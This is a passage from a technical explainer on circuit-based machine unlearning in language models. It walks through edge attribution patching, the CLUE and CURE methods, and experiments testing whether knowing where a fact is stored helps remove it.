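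A researcher can test a single edge by comparing two prompts. Suppose the clean prompt is "The novelist Agnes Tull was born in", which the model completes with "Trieste", and the corrupted prompt names a different novelist, born in Oslo. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the signal on one edge with that edge's signal from the corrupted prompt. If "Trieste" becomes much less likely, the answer depends on something the edge carried. This test, called activation patching, takes one run per edge, so testing every edge in the model above would take more than 540,000 runs for each pair of prompts.

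### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. In the version given by Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

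where $a_u$ is the output of the upstream component, $a_v$ is the input of the downstream one, and $m$ measures the answer, for example by the model's score for "Trieste" minus its score for "Oslo". The gradient comes from the clean prompt. One run on each prompt supplies all the signals, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients.

Take the edge from an attention head to an MLP, and suppose that the head's output has only two numbers. It is $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(0.5, 1.5)$ on the corrupted one, a change of $(-1.5, 0.5)$. If the gradient at the MLP's input is $(0.8, 0.4)$, the score is

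$$(-1.5)(0.8) + (0.5)(0.4) = -1.0$$

If "Trieste" led "Oslo" by 3 points, patching this edge should cut the lead to about 2. A second head might change by a larger amount, $(-1, 2)$, but its score would be $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$ because a change in that direction doesn't affect the lead. Edges can also have positive scores, which means they work against the answer. Researchers often rank edges by the size of the score and ignore the sign.

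This gradient measures the effect of changing a signal inside the model, whereas the gradient in influence estimates measures the effect of changing the model's weights. A high score shows that the answer depends on an edge, but editing the weights at either end may not be the best way to remove the fact.

### Why average over several steps?

A gradient at one point can miss an important edge. Suppose the lead of "Trieste" rises by 3 for each unit of a component's input until the input reaches 1, and then stays flat. The input is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching the edge would remove the whole lead of 3, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the edge gets a score of zero.

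Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the clean prompt to the corrupted one:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(x(\alpha))}{\partial a_v}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x(\alpha)$ is a mixture of the two prompts' numerical representations, from fully clean at $\alpha = 0$ to fully corrupted at $\alpha = 1$. In the example, a researcher could take four steps, with inputs of 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. The gradients at these inputs are 0, 0, 3 and 3. Multiplying their average, 1.5, by the change in the input, $-2$, gives the true effect, $-3$. In a real model the result is approximate, because the other signals change along the path too.

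### CLUE: a circuit to forget and a circuit to keep

A developer who has found the circuit for Tull's birthplace still doesn't know which of its components the model also needs to recall where her translator, Piero Sandrin, was born. Chen and colleagues designed CLUE to distinguish these shared components from the rest of the circuit. It extracts a forget circuit from the forget set and a retain circuit from the retain set. Instead of the attribution formula above, it uses Edge Pruning, which searches for a small subgraph with nearly the same output as the full model. The nodes are components such as MLPs and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads, although Chen and colleagues call them neurons. The graph contains no training examples.

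CLUE next works out how the inputs to each component combine. In an AND gate, a component has its effect only if all its inputs are active. In an OR gate, one active input is enough. Two kinds of patching tell them apart:

- **Noising** starts from the clean run and corrupts one input at a time. This breaks an AND gate at once, but an OR gate keeps working because another input can take over.
- **Denoising** starts from the corrupted run and restores one clean input at a time. This revives an OR gate, but an AND gate stays inactive until all its inputs are back.

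An edge that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, and an edge that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate. If both methods detect an edge, the inputs add up. CLUE treats such sums as OR gates in the forget circuit, where every input must be removed to eliminate the effect completely. It treats them as AND gates in the retain circuit, where every input must stay to preserve the full effect.

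CLUE then gives each component a value of 1 (keep) or 0 (edit) and looks for values that satisfy

$$\Phi_f \wedge \Phi_r \wedge \neg o_f \wedge o_r$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". $\Phi_f$ and $\Phi_r$ spell out the gates of the two circuits, and $o_f$ and $o_r$ are their outputs. The forget circuit has to end up off and the retain circuit on. A satisfiability solver, a program for logic puzzles of this kind, does the search. Components with a value of 0 form the forget group, and those with a value of 1 form the retain group. Sometimes no set of values works, because a component would have to be both 0 and 1. Such components form the conflict group, which the solver keeps as small as it can.

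### Why the gate type matters

Suppose the circuit for Tull's birthplace has inputs X and Y, and the circuit for Sandrin's has inputs Y and Z. The developer wants to remove the first answer and keep the second. The table shows how CLUE would sort the components.

| Gate for Tull (X, Y) | Gate for Sandrin (Y, Z) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | AND | Forget | Conflict | Retain |
| AND | AND | Forget | Retain | Retain |
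| OR | OR | Forget | Forget | Retain |

In the first row, either X or Y is enough to produce Tull's birthplace, so both have to change to remove it. This also harms Sandrin's answer, which needs Y. In the second row, Tull's answer needs X and Y together, so changing X is enough and Y can stay as it is. In the third row, Y has to change again, but this does no harm because Z can produce Sandrin's answer alone. The connections are the same in all three rows, so a developer who knew only which components each circuit uses could not tell these cases apart.

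With an AND gate for Tull and an OR gate for Sandrin, several solutions work. The developer could edit X, or edit Y and keep Z. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with two valid solutions, neither logically preferable to the other. The unedited component also keeps whatever it contributed to the forgotten answer. The gates also simplify the model by representing every component as either on or off, whereas an MLP with millions of weights may contribute a little to many answers.

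### Training each group

CLUE changes the weights in two stages. In terms of the mask $m$, which sets which weights can change, the first stage sets $m$ to 1 for the forget group and 0 everywhere else, and minimises only the forget loss. The second stage sets $m$ to 1 for the conflict group and minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The first stage lasts one pass through the data and the second lasts five. The retain group needs no loss, because CLUE leaves it unchanged, along with every component outside the two circuits. For the forget loss, Chen and colleagues mainly use preference optimisation, which trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know".

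### What CLUE achieved

Chen and colleagues tested CLUE with Zephyr-7B-beta on the biology and computer-security questions of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and with Llama 2 7B on harmful prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They avoided TOFU because a model has to learn the benchmark's fictional authors through fine-tuning, which would alter the circuits for other tasks.

Each retain set covered one narrow task: resolving pronouns (Winogrande), judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), or evaluating logical expressions (Bool). They compared CLUE with four other localisation methods (WAGLE, DEPN, MEMIT and PCGU) and with gradient ascent, NPO and preference optimisation applied to all weights. The table shows some results, in per cent, with SST-2 as the retain set.

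| Forget set | Method | Weights changed | Errors on forget set | Accuracy on SST-2 | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security | Before unlearning | – | 44.5 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
| | Preference optimisation | 100 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 35.2 |
| | WAGLE | 90.0 | 70.8 | 77.1 | 38.4 |
| | CLUE | 58.2 | 73.3 | 91.0 | 38.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Before unlearning | – | 35.5 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
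| | Preference optimisation | 100 | 68.5 | 44.6 | 38.2 |
| | WAGLE | 90.0 | 69.8 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| | CLUE | 56.2 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 45.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Before unlearning | – | 29.4 | 76.4 | 66.4 |
| | Preference optimisation | 100 | 62.3 | 22.5 | 39.6 |
| | WAGLE | 90.0 | 66.3 | 76.1 | 43.4 |
| | CLUE | 54.9 | 68.1 | 88.3 | 45.5 |

CLUE's error rate on WMDP was close to the 75 per cent that guessing would give, so it removed nearly all the measured knowledge of computer security. It had the highest accuracy on the retained task and on the general tests for all twelve pairs of forget and retain sets, and the most errors on the forget set for ten of them.

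General accuracy still fell severely, from 62.4 to 38.8 per cent in the first block of the table, only slightly better than with WAGLE. Accuracy on the retained task rose above its starting point, so the second stage of training taught the model the task as well as preserving it. With Winogrande as the retain set, the edited model scored 99.2 per cent on that task's test questions but only 61.0 per cent on Winogrande in the suite of general tests. The two tests may present the questions differently, but the gap suggests that the high score reflects practice on one format more than a preserved ability.

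CLUE also edits more than half of the weights, which is a lot for a localisation method. With SST-2 and the computer-security questions, 3.7 per cent of components fell into the forget group and 44.2 per cent into the conflict group. Judging the mood of a sentence has little to do with cyberattacks, so much of this overlap may come from components that the model needs for almost any text. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of edges, forgetting got worse as the circuits shrank.

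Chen and colleagues built retain sets from one to ten tasks, drawn at random from twelve. As the number of tasks grew, general accuracy tended to rise and forgetting became weaker, probably because more components ended up in the conflict group. With MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as the retain set, CLUE removed more of the targeted knowledge than WAGLE and preserved nearly as much of the rest.

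The ablations support the use of separate groups. Without the first stage, errors on the forget set dropped by 4.5 points. Training all the weights in the second stage, instead of only the conflict group, lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 26.4 points, and training the conflict group before the forget group lowered it by 19.2 points. None of these tests removes the gates or replaces the groups with random ones of the same size, so it is unclear how much the logic contributes beyond restricting training to fewer weights.

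CLUE computes its circuits once, before training, although the circuits change as the weights change. When Chen and colleagues extracted them again after unlearning, the conflict group for SST-2 and computer security had shrunk from 44.2 to 28.0 per cent, and the forget group had grown from 3.7 to 8.6. They conclude that training separated the two circuits. But the new forget circuit may partly reflect how the model refuses, since the model now answers the forget questions differently.

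### CURE: joining a data graph to model circuits

CLUE starts from a given retain set. *CURE*, by a different team (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), uses a data graph to choose which examples to retain and uses circuits to choose which weights to change. It removes records from a language model that recommends films or books. A prompt lists what a user has liked and asks whether the user will like another item, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". Users and items are the nodes of the data graph, and each edge is a recorded interaction, such as a rating. A deletion request lists the interactions to remove.

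CURE scores the model's edges with the attribution formula above, taking the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No" as $m$. The difficulty is to make a good corrupted prompt, because a user's history can be long and only a small change is allowed. CURE swaps a single item in these steps:

1. It finds the three items in the history that most affect the answer, judged by the gradients of their tokens.
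2. It ranks all items by personalised PageRank, a random walk with restarts like the one in GraphSU, and takes the 50 closest to the user's tastes.
3. For each of the three influential items, it picks the 10 least related of those 50 as possible replacements. This gives at most 30 corrupted prompts, all of which still look like something the user might have liked.
4. It runs the model on each and keeps the prompt that lowers the lead of "Yes" the most.

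A simpler version of CURE doesn't need a corrupted prompt and estimates the effect of setting each edge's signal to zero. Both versions build the circuit backwards from the answer by repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.

The data graph has a second use. For each interaction to be forgotten, CURE ranks the remaining ones by personalised PageRank and keeps about six of the closest as retained examples. It extracts circuits for the forgotten and retained examples and sorts the components by overlap, without considering gates:

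- **Forget-specific** components appear only in the forget circuit, and CURE updates them with the forget loss alone.
- **Retain-specific** components appear only in the retain circuit. CURE updates them with the retain loss alone, whereas CLUE would leave them unchanged.
- **Shared** components appear in both circuits, and CURE updates them with both losses after removing any conflict between the gradients.

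The forget loss pushes the model's predictions away from those of the original model, and the retain loss keeps them close. Like the loss in gradient ascent, this forget loss has no lower limit.

To remove a conflict, CURE subtracts from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If $g_R$ and $g_F$ are the gradients of the retain and forget losses and $g_R \cdot g_F$ is negative, the adjusted retain gradient is

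$$g_R - \frac{g_R \cdot g_F}{\|g_F\|^2}\,g_F$$

and CURE adjusts the forget gradient in the same way. Suppose that $g_R = (2, 0)$ and $g_F = (-1, 1)$, with weights of 0.6 for retaining and 0.4 for forgetting. An ordinary update would follow the weighted sum, $(0.8, 0.4)$. Its inner product with $g_F$ is $-0.4$, so a step against this sum would raise the forget loss and undo some of the forgetting. After adjustment, the two gradients are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their weighted sum is $(0.6, 1.0)$. This has positive inner products with both original gradients, so a small step lowers both losses.

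Chen and colleagues also prove that one small step of CURE lowers the combined loss at least as much as an ordinary step if the two gradients have similar sizes and each specialised group matters more for its own loss. The result doesn't guarantee a better model after a full training run.

### CURE's results

Chen and colleagues tested CURE on film ratings from MovieLens-1M and book ratings from GoodReads. The test was demanding because the model had to forget 20 per cent of its training data. Retraining was practical, so they could compare each edited model with a retrained reference. The table gives the results for the version with corrupted prompts. AUC measures how well the model ranks liked items above disliked ones, with 50 for chance and 100 for a perfect ranking. Divergence measures how much the model's predictions on the forgotten data differ from those of the retrained reference,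 so lower is better.

| Dataset and model | AUC | Accuracy (%) | Divergence | Time (seconds) | Time to retrain (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodReads, GPT-2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 0.98 | 600 | 15,800 |
| GoodReads, Llama 2 7B | 75.3 | 72.6 | 0.91 | 4,100 | 128,000 |
| MovieLens, GPT-2 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 1.93 | 1,700 | 29,300 |
| MovieLens, Llama 2 7B | 79.1 | 72.8 | 1.61 | 11,300 | 132,300 |

On GoodReads with GPT-2, CURE came close to the retrained reference, which had an AUC of 74.2 and an accuracy of 70.9 per cent. CURE also had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence of the methods that avoid full retraining in all four settings. Some reported divergences are above 1, the measure's maximum in its usual units, so Chen and colleagues must have rescaled it, and the values are useful only for comparison.

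The CURE paper describes its method as up to 3.5 times as fast as E2URec, an earlier method for recommendation models. The results for Llama 2 on GoodReads match that figure, but with the same model on MovieLens, CURE was only about twice as fast.

The best evidence that the circuits help is the comparison with PCGrad, which uses the same kind of gradient adjustment but doesn't sort components by circuit. PCGrad did worse on both forgetting and recommendation. The comparison isolates the effect of the circuits only if both methods trained on the same retained examples.

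There is less evidence for the data graph. On GoodReads with GPT-2, the version that uses the graph to make corrupted prompts had a divergence of 0.98, against 1.03 for the simpler version, which makes none. Chen and colleagues did not compare retained examples chosen using the graph with random ones. The request is also too large for the choice to be very selective. It covers 20 per cent of the training data, so six different retained examples for each forgotten one would amount to 120 per cent, and only 80 per cent remains. At least a third of the choices must therefore be repeats, and the retained examples could include most of the remaining data.

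### Would CURE work on ordinary text?

CURE comes closer than CLUE to a complete graph because it covers both the data and the components. But recommendation suits this design unusually well, because the interaction graph already exists in the company's records. CURE therefore doesn't have to extract facts from sentences, an error-prone step that GraphSU needs.

The answer is also a single "Yes" or "No", which gives a natural measure for scoring edges. A biography of Agnes Tull could mention Trieste in many ways, and a developer would have to decide which words to measure and how to corrupt the text minimally. Swapping one name might change the grammar, the number of tokens and several facts at once.

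Protecting the closest neighbours is also riskier with ordinary text than with film ratings. A retained rating may only hint at a forgotten one, but CURE's six nearest examples could include the two sentences that together reveal Tull's birthplace. Chen and colleagues measured only the quality of recommendations, so their results don't show whether the edited models could still write or answer general questions.

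### Reducing the graph to five layers

A developer can use edge scores without building a full circuit. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, wanted to make changes large enough to survive quantization, which stores weights with less precision, and so they concentrated the changes in a few layers. They chose the layers for the biology questions of WMDP as follows:

1. They took 50 forget examples. For each one, the clean prompt contained the question and its correct answer, and the corrupted prompt had a wrong answer in the same position. Both prompts had the same number of tokens, because the path between them would otherwise make no sense.
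2. They scored every edge with integrated gradients, using five steps.
3. For each edge, they averaged the absolute value of the score over the 50 examples.
4. They added up the averages of all edges that lead into each MLP and ranked the MLPs by this total.
5. They selected the top five and froze the rest of the model.

Taking absolute values before averaging stops opposite effects from cancelling. An edge that scores +0.4 on one question and −0.4 on another averages 0.4 instead of zero. The drawback is that an edge that works against the right answer counts as much as one that supports it.

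Counting from zero, the five highest-ranked layers were 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 27, 35, 22, 21 and 25 for Qwen3 8B. On Llama, the ranking took about 20 minutes on one H200 graphics processor, and the top five layers were the same with 20 or 50 examples and with three or five steps. Sadhu and colleagues warn that splitting the model across several processors sets every score to zero without an error message, which would make the choice of layers arbitrary.

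A stable ranking could still have a consistent bias. An MLP in a later layer has more components before it and so more incoming edges, which tends to raise its total. This may partly explain why the five layers chosen for Llama include the model's last three. The ranking also leaves out attention heads, although Sadhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models stored some facts there.

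The five MLPs in Llama contain about 880 million weights, or 11 per cent of the model. The ranking uses only forget examples, so it doesn't show whether layer 30 also matters for harmless biology. Sadhu and colleagues deal with this later in two ways. They identify which weights in the five layers strongly affect predictions on retained questions and block changes to them, and they add a penalty for changing those predictions.

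### When examples use different circuits

Averaging over 50 examples assumes that they rely on much the same layers. Cheng and colleagues compared the circuits of examples that were easy to unlearn with those of examples that were hard to unlearn, and found systematic differences. The easy examples used shorter paths in the early and middle layers, while the hard ones used longer paths that ended closer to the output.

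They turned this into a score that predicts difficulty. First they ran a version of gradient difference to find a small set of examples that it removed easily and another set that resisted it. They repeated the runs with five random seeds and kept the examples that appeared every time. They then extracted a circuit from each set. For any other example, let $s_E$ be the similarity of its circuit to the easy one and $s_H$ its similarity to the hard one. The score is

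$$\frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

It runs from 0 for easy to 1 for hard. An example with $s_E = 0.6$ and $s_H = 0.8$ scores about 0.67.

To test the score, Cheng and colleagues used it to pick easier and harder forget sets from TOFU, then ran four unlearning methods on them. They measured success as 100 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Average success was 57.8 on the benchmark's usual forget set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. Unlearning the hard set also damaged retained answers slightly more, with a score of 64.3 compared with 66.7.

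The hard examples were those whose circuits resembled the circuits of examples that resisted gradient difference, so some of the effect was expected. But the hard set reduced success by 18.3 points with NPO and by only 10.2 with gradient difference itself, which suggests that the score measures more than the weaknesses of one method. The score could help a developer find the parts of a deletion request that are likely to fail. If those parts depend on deeper layers than the rest, using one list of layers for the whole request may suit the easy examples better than the hard ones.

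## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell us where to edit?

A developer who uses a graph of components assumes that the way to edit a fact is to change the parts of the model that store it. Researchers have tested this assumption by controlling where a model stores its facts, with mixed results.

The assumption runs together three claims that need different evidence. Suppose a graph highlights one MLP when the model gives Agnes Tull's birthplace.

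- The MLP is active for the fact. A researcher can show this by recording the model's internal signals, but the MLP may respond in the same way to any question about a novelist.
- The fact depends on the MLP. Activation patching can show this.
- Editing the MLP removes the fact with the least harm. To show this, a researcher has to unlearn the fact by changing the MLP, repeat the run on an equally large part of the model elsewhere, and compare the damage.

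A circuit provides evidence about which components an answer depends on, but not about where to edit, although developers often treat it as both. A change anywhere on the path to the output could make the model lose the answer, and the MLP that supplies the fact may supply many others too.

### A test with the location fixed in advance

To test whether knowing where a fact is stored tells us where to edit, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, decided beforehand where the model would store the target facts. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with 400 of TOFU's question-answer pairs to forget and 3,600 to keep.

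Following earlier work, they assumed that a model stores facts mainly in the value vectors of its MLPs. An MLP turns its input into a list of activations, one for each neuron, and its output is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector, a list of weights that stays the same for every input. The experiment had four steps:

1. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the retain set, changing all its weights. This model had never seen the forget set, so it served as the retrained reference.
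2. They chose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random as the target region. They then trained the reference on the forget set but changed only those vectors, so all the new knowledge had to enter there.
3. They chose another 10 per cent at random from the remaining vectors.
4. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, changing only the target region in one run (Oracle) and only the other region in the other (Random).

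In Llama, each region contains about 46,000 value vectors and 188 million weights, or 2.3 per cent of the model. Oracle uses a perfect map of where the facts went in, so it should do better if the map helps.

A method can appear to forget well because it gives up more utility. To compare the whole trade-off, Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions and scored each mixture. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to get the rest right, its extraction strength is 0.7. AUES is the area under a curve that plots forgetting against retention, both based on extraction strength, and higher is better. MU95 is TOFU's forget quality when utility has dropped to 95 per cent of its starting value. The reported MU95 values are negative,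 so they must be logarithms of the p-value, and values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Unlearning method | AUES, Random | AUES, Oracle | MU95, Random | MU95, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| | NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| | DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| | RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |
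| OLMo 2 7B | Weighted gradient ascent | 0.609 | 0.605 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| | NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
| | DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
| | RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the most weight to the tokens the model predicts most confidently. DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". RMU pushes the model's internal representation of the forget text in a random direction.

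Oracle did better in nine of the sixteen comparisons, about what chance would give. No difference was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not strictly depend on changing one particular set of weights.

However, all the MU95 scores are far below a pass. The best, −8.56, corresponds to a p-value of at most about 0.0002, while a pass usually requires at least 0.05. None of these runs made the model resemble the reference while keeping 95 per cent of its utility, so a perfect map might still help a better unlearning method. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this possibility with a more direct method, which trains each MLP's output to match the reference's. On Llama, changing the random region reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the target region.

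Lee and colleagues also tested Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE, three existing methods for finding the right value vectors. With NPO applied to the top-ranked 10 per cent, all three did worse than random vectors on both measures and both models. On OLMo, random vectors had an AUES of 0.582, and the best of the three methods had 0.542. Lee and colleagues adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to rank value vectors, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But WAGLE also did no better than random selection in its original form, which ranks individual weights and updates the top 80 per cent of them. Its AUES was 0.532, against 0.536 for random weights, and its MU95 was −13.54, against −11.40.

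### How other weights can do the same job

An MLP adds up its value vectors, so a change to one can offset a change to another. Imagine an MLP with two neurons, where each value vector is a single number that says how hard the neuron pushes towards "Trieste". Both numbers start at 0, and training on example A raises the one for neuron 1 to 3. The developer can cancel the effect on the original question either by returning neuron 1 to 0 or by lowering neuron 2 to −6:

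| Question | Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | Push before unlearning | Push after editing neuron 1 | Push after editing neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tull's birthplace | 2 and 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The same question, reworded | 2 and 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Another novelist's birthplace | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Both edits pass a test that uses only the original question. Only the edit to neuron 1 also works on the rewording and doesn't change the model's answer about the other novelist. With 46,000 vectors to adjust instead of one, training can probably find a combination that works on many questions at once, which would explain why Random did so well. An edit to the wrong weights might still fail on untested questions.

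Lee and colleagues also made the two regions easy to interchange by scattering both at random through the model, so that every MLP had vectors from each. Under ordinary training, a fact might depend on only a few layers, and editing the wrong layers could be much worse than editing the wrong neurons in the right ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that confining training to one region is artificial, and they did not examine attention layers.

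### Does the right location make forgetting more thorough?

Defenders of localisation can reply that editing the right location matters for whether the knowledge is really gone, even if it matters little for how the model answers ordinary questions. The best evidence for this comes from *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026). The researchers continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on details of 1,200 synthetic people, such as phone numbers and birth cities, mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary text.

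Boglioni and colleagues divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, chosen at random. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. They then used three groups for the forget set and the other three for the retain set.

Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring back the details they were meant to remove. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it surpassed the best existing methods at both removing the details and resisting these attacks.

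This is consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose two measures don't include attempts to recover the knowledge. In the two-neuron example, editing neuron 2 hides the answer but leaves the 3 in neuron 1, where a reworded question or a little further training might expose it. A correct map may therefore make unlearning harder to reverse without improving the ordinary trade-off between forgetting and retention.

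The LACUNA experiment also gives localisation an advantage that it would lack in practice, because the people to forget and the people to keep have separate weights. A method with the correct map therefore avoids the retained people's weights. In the TOFU experiment, by contrast, the retain set had trained every weight, including those in the target region. The existing methods in LACUNA use different losses, so they may differ from the successful one in more than location.

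Boglioni and colleagues knew the correct weights because they had chosen them before training, not because a graph had found them. A classifier they trained to detect signs of the masked training in the weights did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.485 against 0.438. A graph whose nodes are layers or attention heads could not show which weights were chosen, because those weights are scattered individually through the model. The experiment suggests that knowing the correct weights is useful, but it doesn't show that circuit methods can find them.

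Sadhu and colleagues, who rank MLPs by edge attribution, offer a different rebuttal to Lee and colleagues. When they replaced their chosen layers with one random selection of the same size, the method removed less knowledge and did more damage. They also present this as an answer to *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), which they cite as a negative result although its full title describes robust unlearning through localisation.

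The rebuttal is weaker than they suggest. They describe Lee and colleagues' negative result as one about gradient-based attribution, but the central experiment involved no attribution, because Lee and colleagues chose the regions themselves. They also say that editing the chosen layers and editing random ones caused equal forgetting, although accuracy on the forget questions was 0.430 with the chosen layers and 0.500 with the random ones. They add that the circuit's edge scores changed more when they edited the circuit than when they edited random layers, but this is to be expected. The damage from editing random layers still matters, because it may mean that some whole layers are bad places to edit. The scattered regions on TOFU could not reveal this, but a single random selection is too little to establish it.

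### When the map goes out of date

Even a correct map of where a model stores facts describes the model only as it was before the edit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits during ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging sentiment. The lead author also led the work on CLUE.

They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the importance of every edge:

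$$\sum_{\text{edges}} \left| I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}} \right|$$

where $I$ is the effect on the output of intervening on the edge. Circuits moved considerably, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85 per cent accurate. If a developer freezes everything outside the original circuit, the frozen part may include components that the model would have come to use.

Attention components moved much more than MLPs. If models store facts mainly in MLPs, the map should stay accurate for longer, which would help with removing facts. Chen and colleagues argue, however, that localisation seems to work largely because researchers have tried it on knowledge editing and unlearning, where the relevant circuits barely move.

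### Six models with more or less separate biology

A map should be most useful when the knowledge to remove shares little with the rest of the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether such separation makes unlearning less harmful. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same English Wikipedia articles but separated biology from other topics to different degrees.

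In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During the separating phase, biology articles updated only the reserved parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched those parts off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. The phase took up the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training, depending on the model. Longer phases separated biology more on three measures of the models' internal representations, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 per cent.

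Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to all six models: weighted gradient ascent, RMU, and weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. They compared the models at equal forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 and the typical probability of a correct token had therefore fallen by about a third.

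At that point, the loss on retained text had risen about four times less in the most separated models than in the ordinary one under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight divergence regularisation, it had risen about 1.3 times less, and the standard errors overlapped. RMU did little damage to any of the models, so the fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The RMU results were also less regular, because the model with only 20 per cent of separated training did about as well as the most separated ones.

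The benefit partly extended to medicine, chemistry and other topics close to biology, which the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. Models with more separation lost less knowledge of these topics under weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation, but the pattern was unclear for RMU.

These results support localisation where knowledge is separable, since less overlap led to less damage when the data and unlearning methods were the same. Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models.

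But the researchers created this separation during training, using topic labels, so the results don't show that a graph can separate knowledge after training. They also gave the unlearning methods no information about which parts they had reserved for biology, so the benefit came from how they had built the models rather than from knowing where the knowledge was stored. A circuit graph of a finished model can show that Tull's and Sandrin's birthplaces share a neuron, but it doesn't separate them.

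To separate the two facts in advance, the developer would have had to foresee, before training, a request about Tull's birthplace. That is feasible for a broad topic such as biology or computer security, but not for every personal detail in the training data.

How well an unlearning method confines its effects also varies between models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared changes on the forget text with changes on closely related text in four models. One method, Obliviate, had almost no effect on three of them. On the fourth, it produced a larger change on the related text (8.90 per cent) than on the forget text (6.93 per cent). The paper concludes that localisation depends on the method, the model and how the knowledge is distributed, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

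### What the difficulty score says about a single example

Overlap may also explain why some examples are hard to unlearn. Cheng and colleagues score an example's difficulty by comparing its circuit with those of easy and hard examples. They suggest that easy examples rely on a few edges that many examples reuse, so a small disruption is enough to unlearn them. In their account, hard examples would require changing more of the model because they rely on many rarely used edges.

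Easy and hard circuits differ by degree, so no single edge can classify an example. The edge that most favoured the easy examples, from the MLP in layer 2 to the one in layer 6, appeared in 46.6 per cent of easy circuits and 22.6 per cent of hard ones. A direct edge from the MLP in layer 9 to the output appeared in 36.0 per cent of hard circuits and 20.0 per cent of easy ones.

Each example has its own score, but Cheng and colleagues tested the score's predictions on whole forget sets. The gap in success between their easy and hard sets could arise even if many individual scores were wrong. They would have to compare scores with outcomes for individual examples to show that one scoring 0.7 is usually harder to remove than one scoring 0.6.

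Two checks by Cheng and colleagues suggest caution about the score for any single example. When they built the easy and hard circuits with a different unlearning loss, the new scores correlated at 0.76 with the old ones. They call this strong agreement, but it leaves about 42 per cent of the variation unexplained. They also compared their score with an existing measure of difficulty, based on how much an example's probability changes when the weights change slightly. The correlation was −0.27, so examples rated harder on one measure tended to score slightly lower on the other. They conclude that the two measures capture different things. But both are meant to predict which examples resist unlearning, and only results for single examples could show which to trust when they disagree.

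Even with a reliable score, we would not know where to edit. Cheng and colleagues leave targeted edits based on an example's circuit to future work.

### Do two methods that agree confirm each other?

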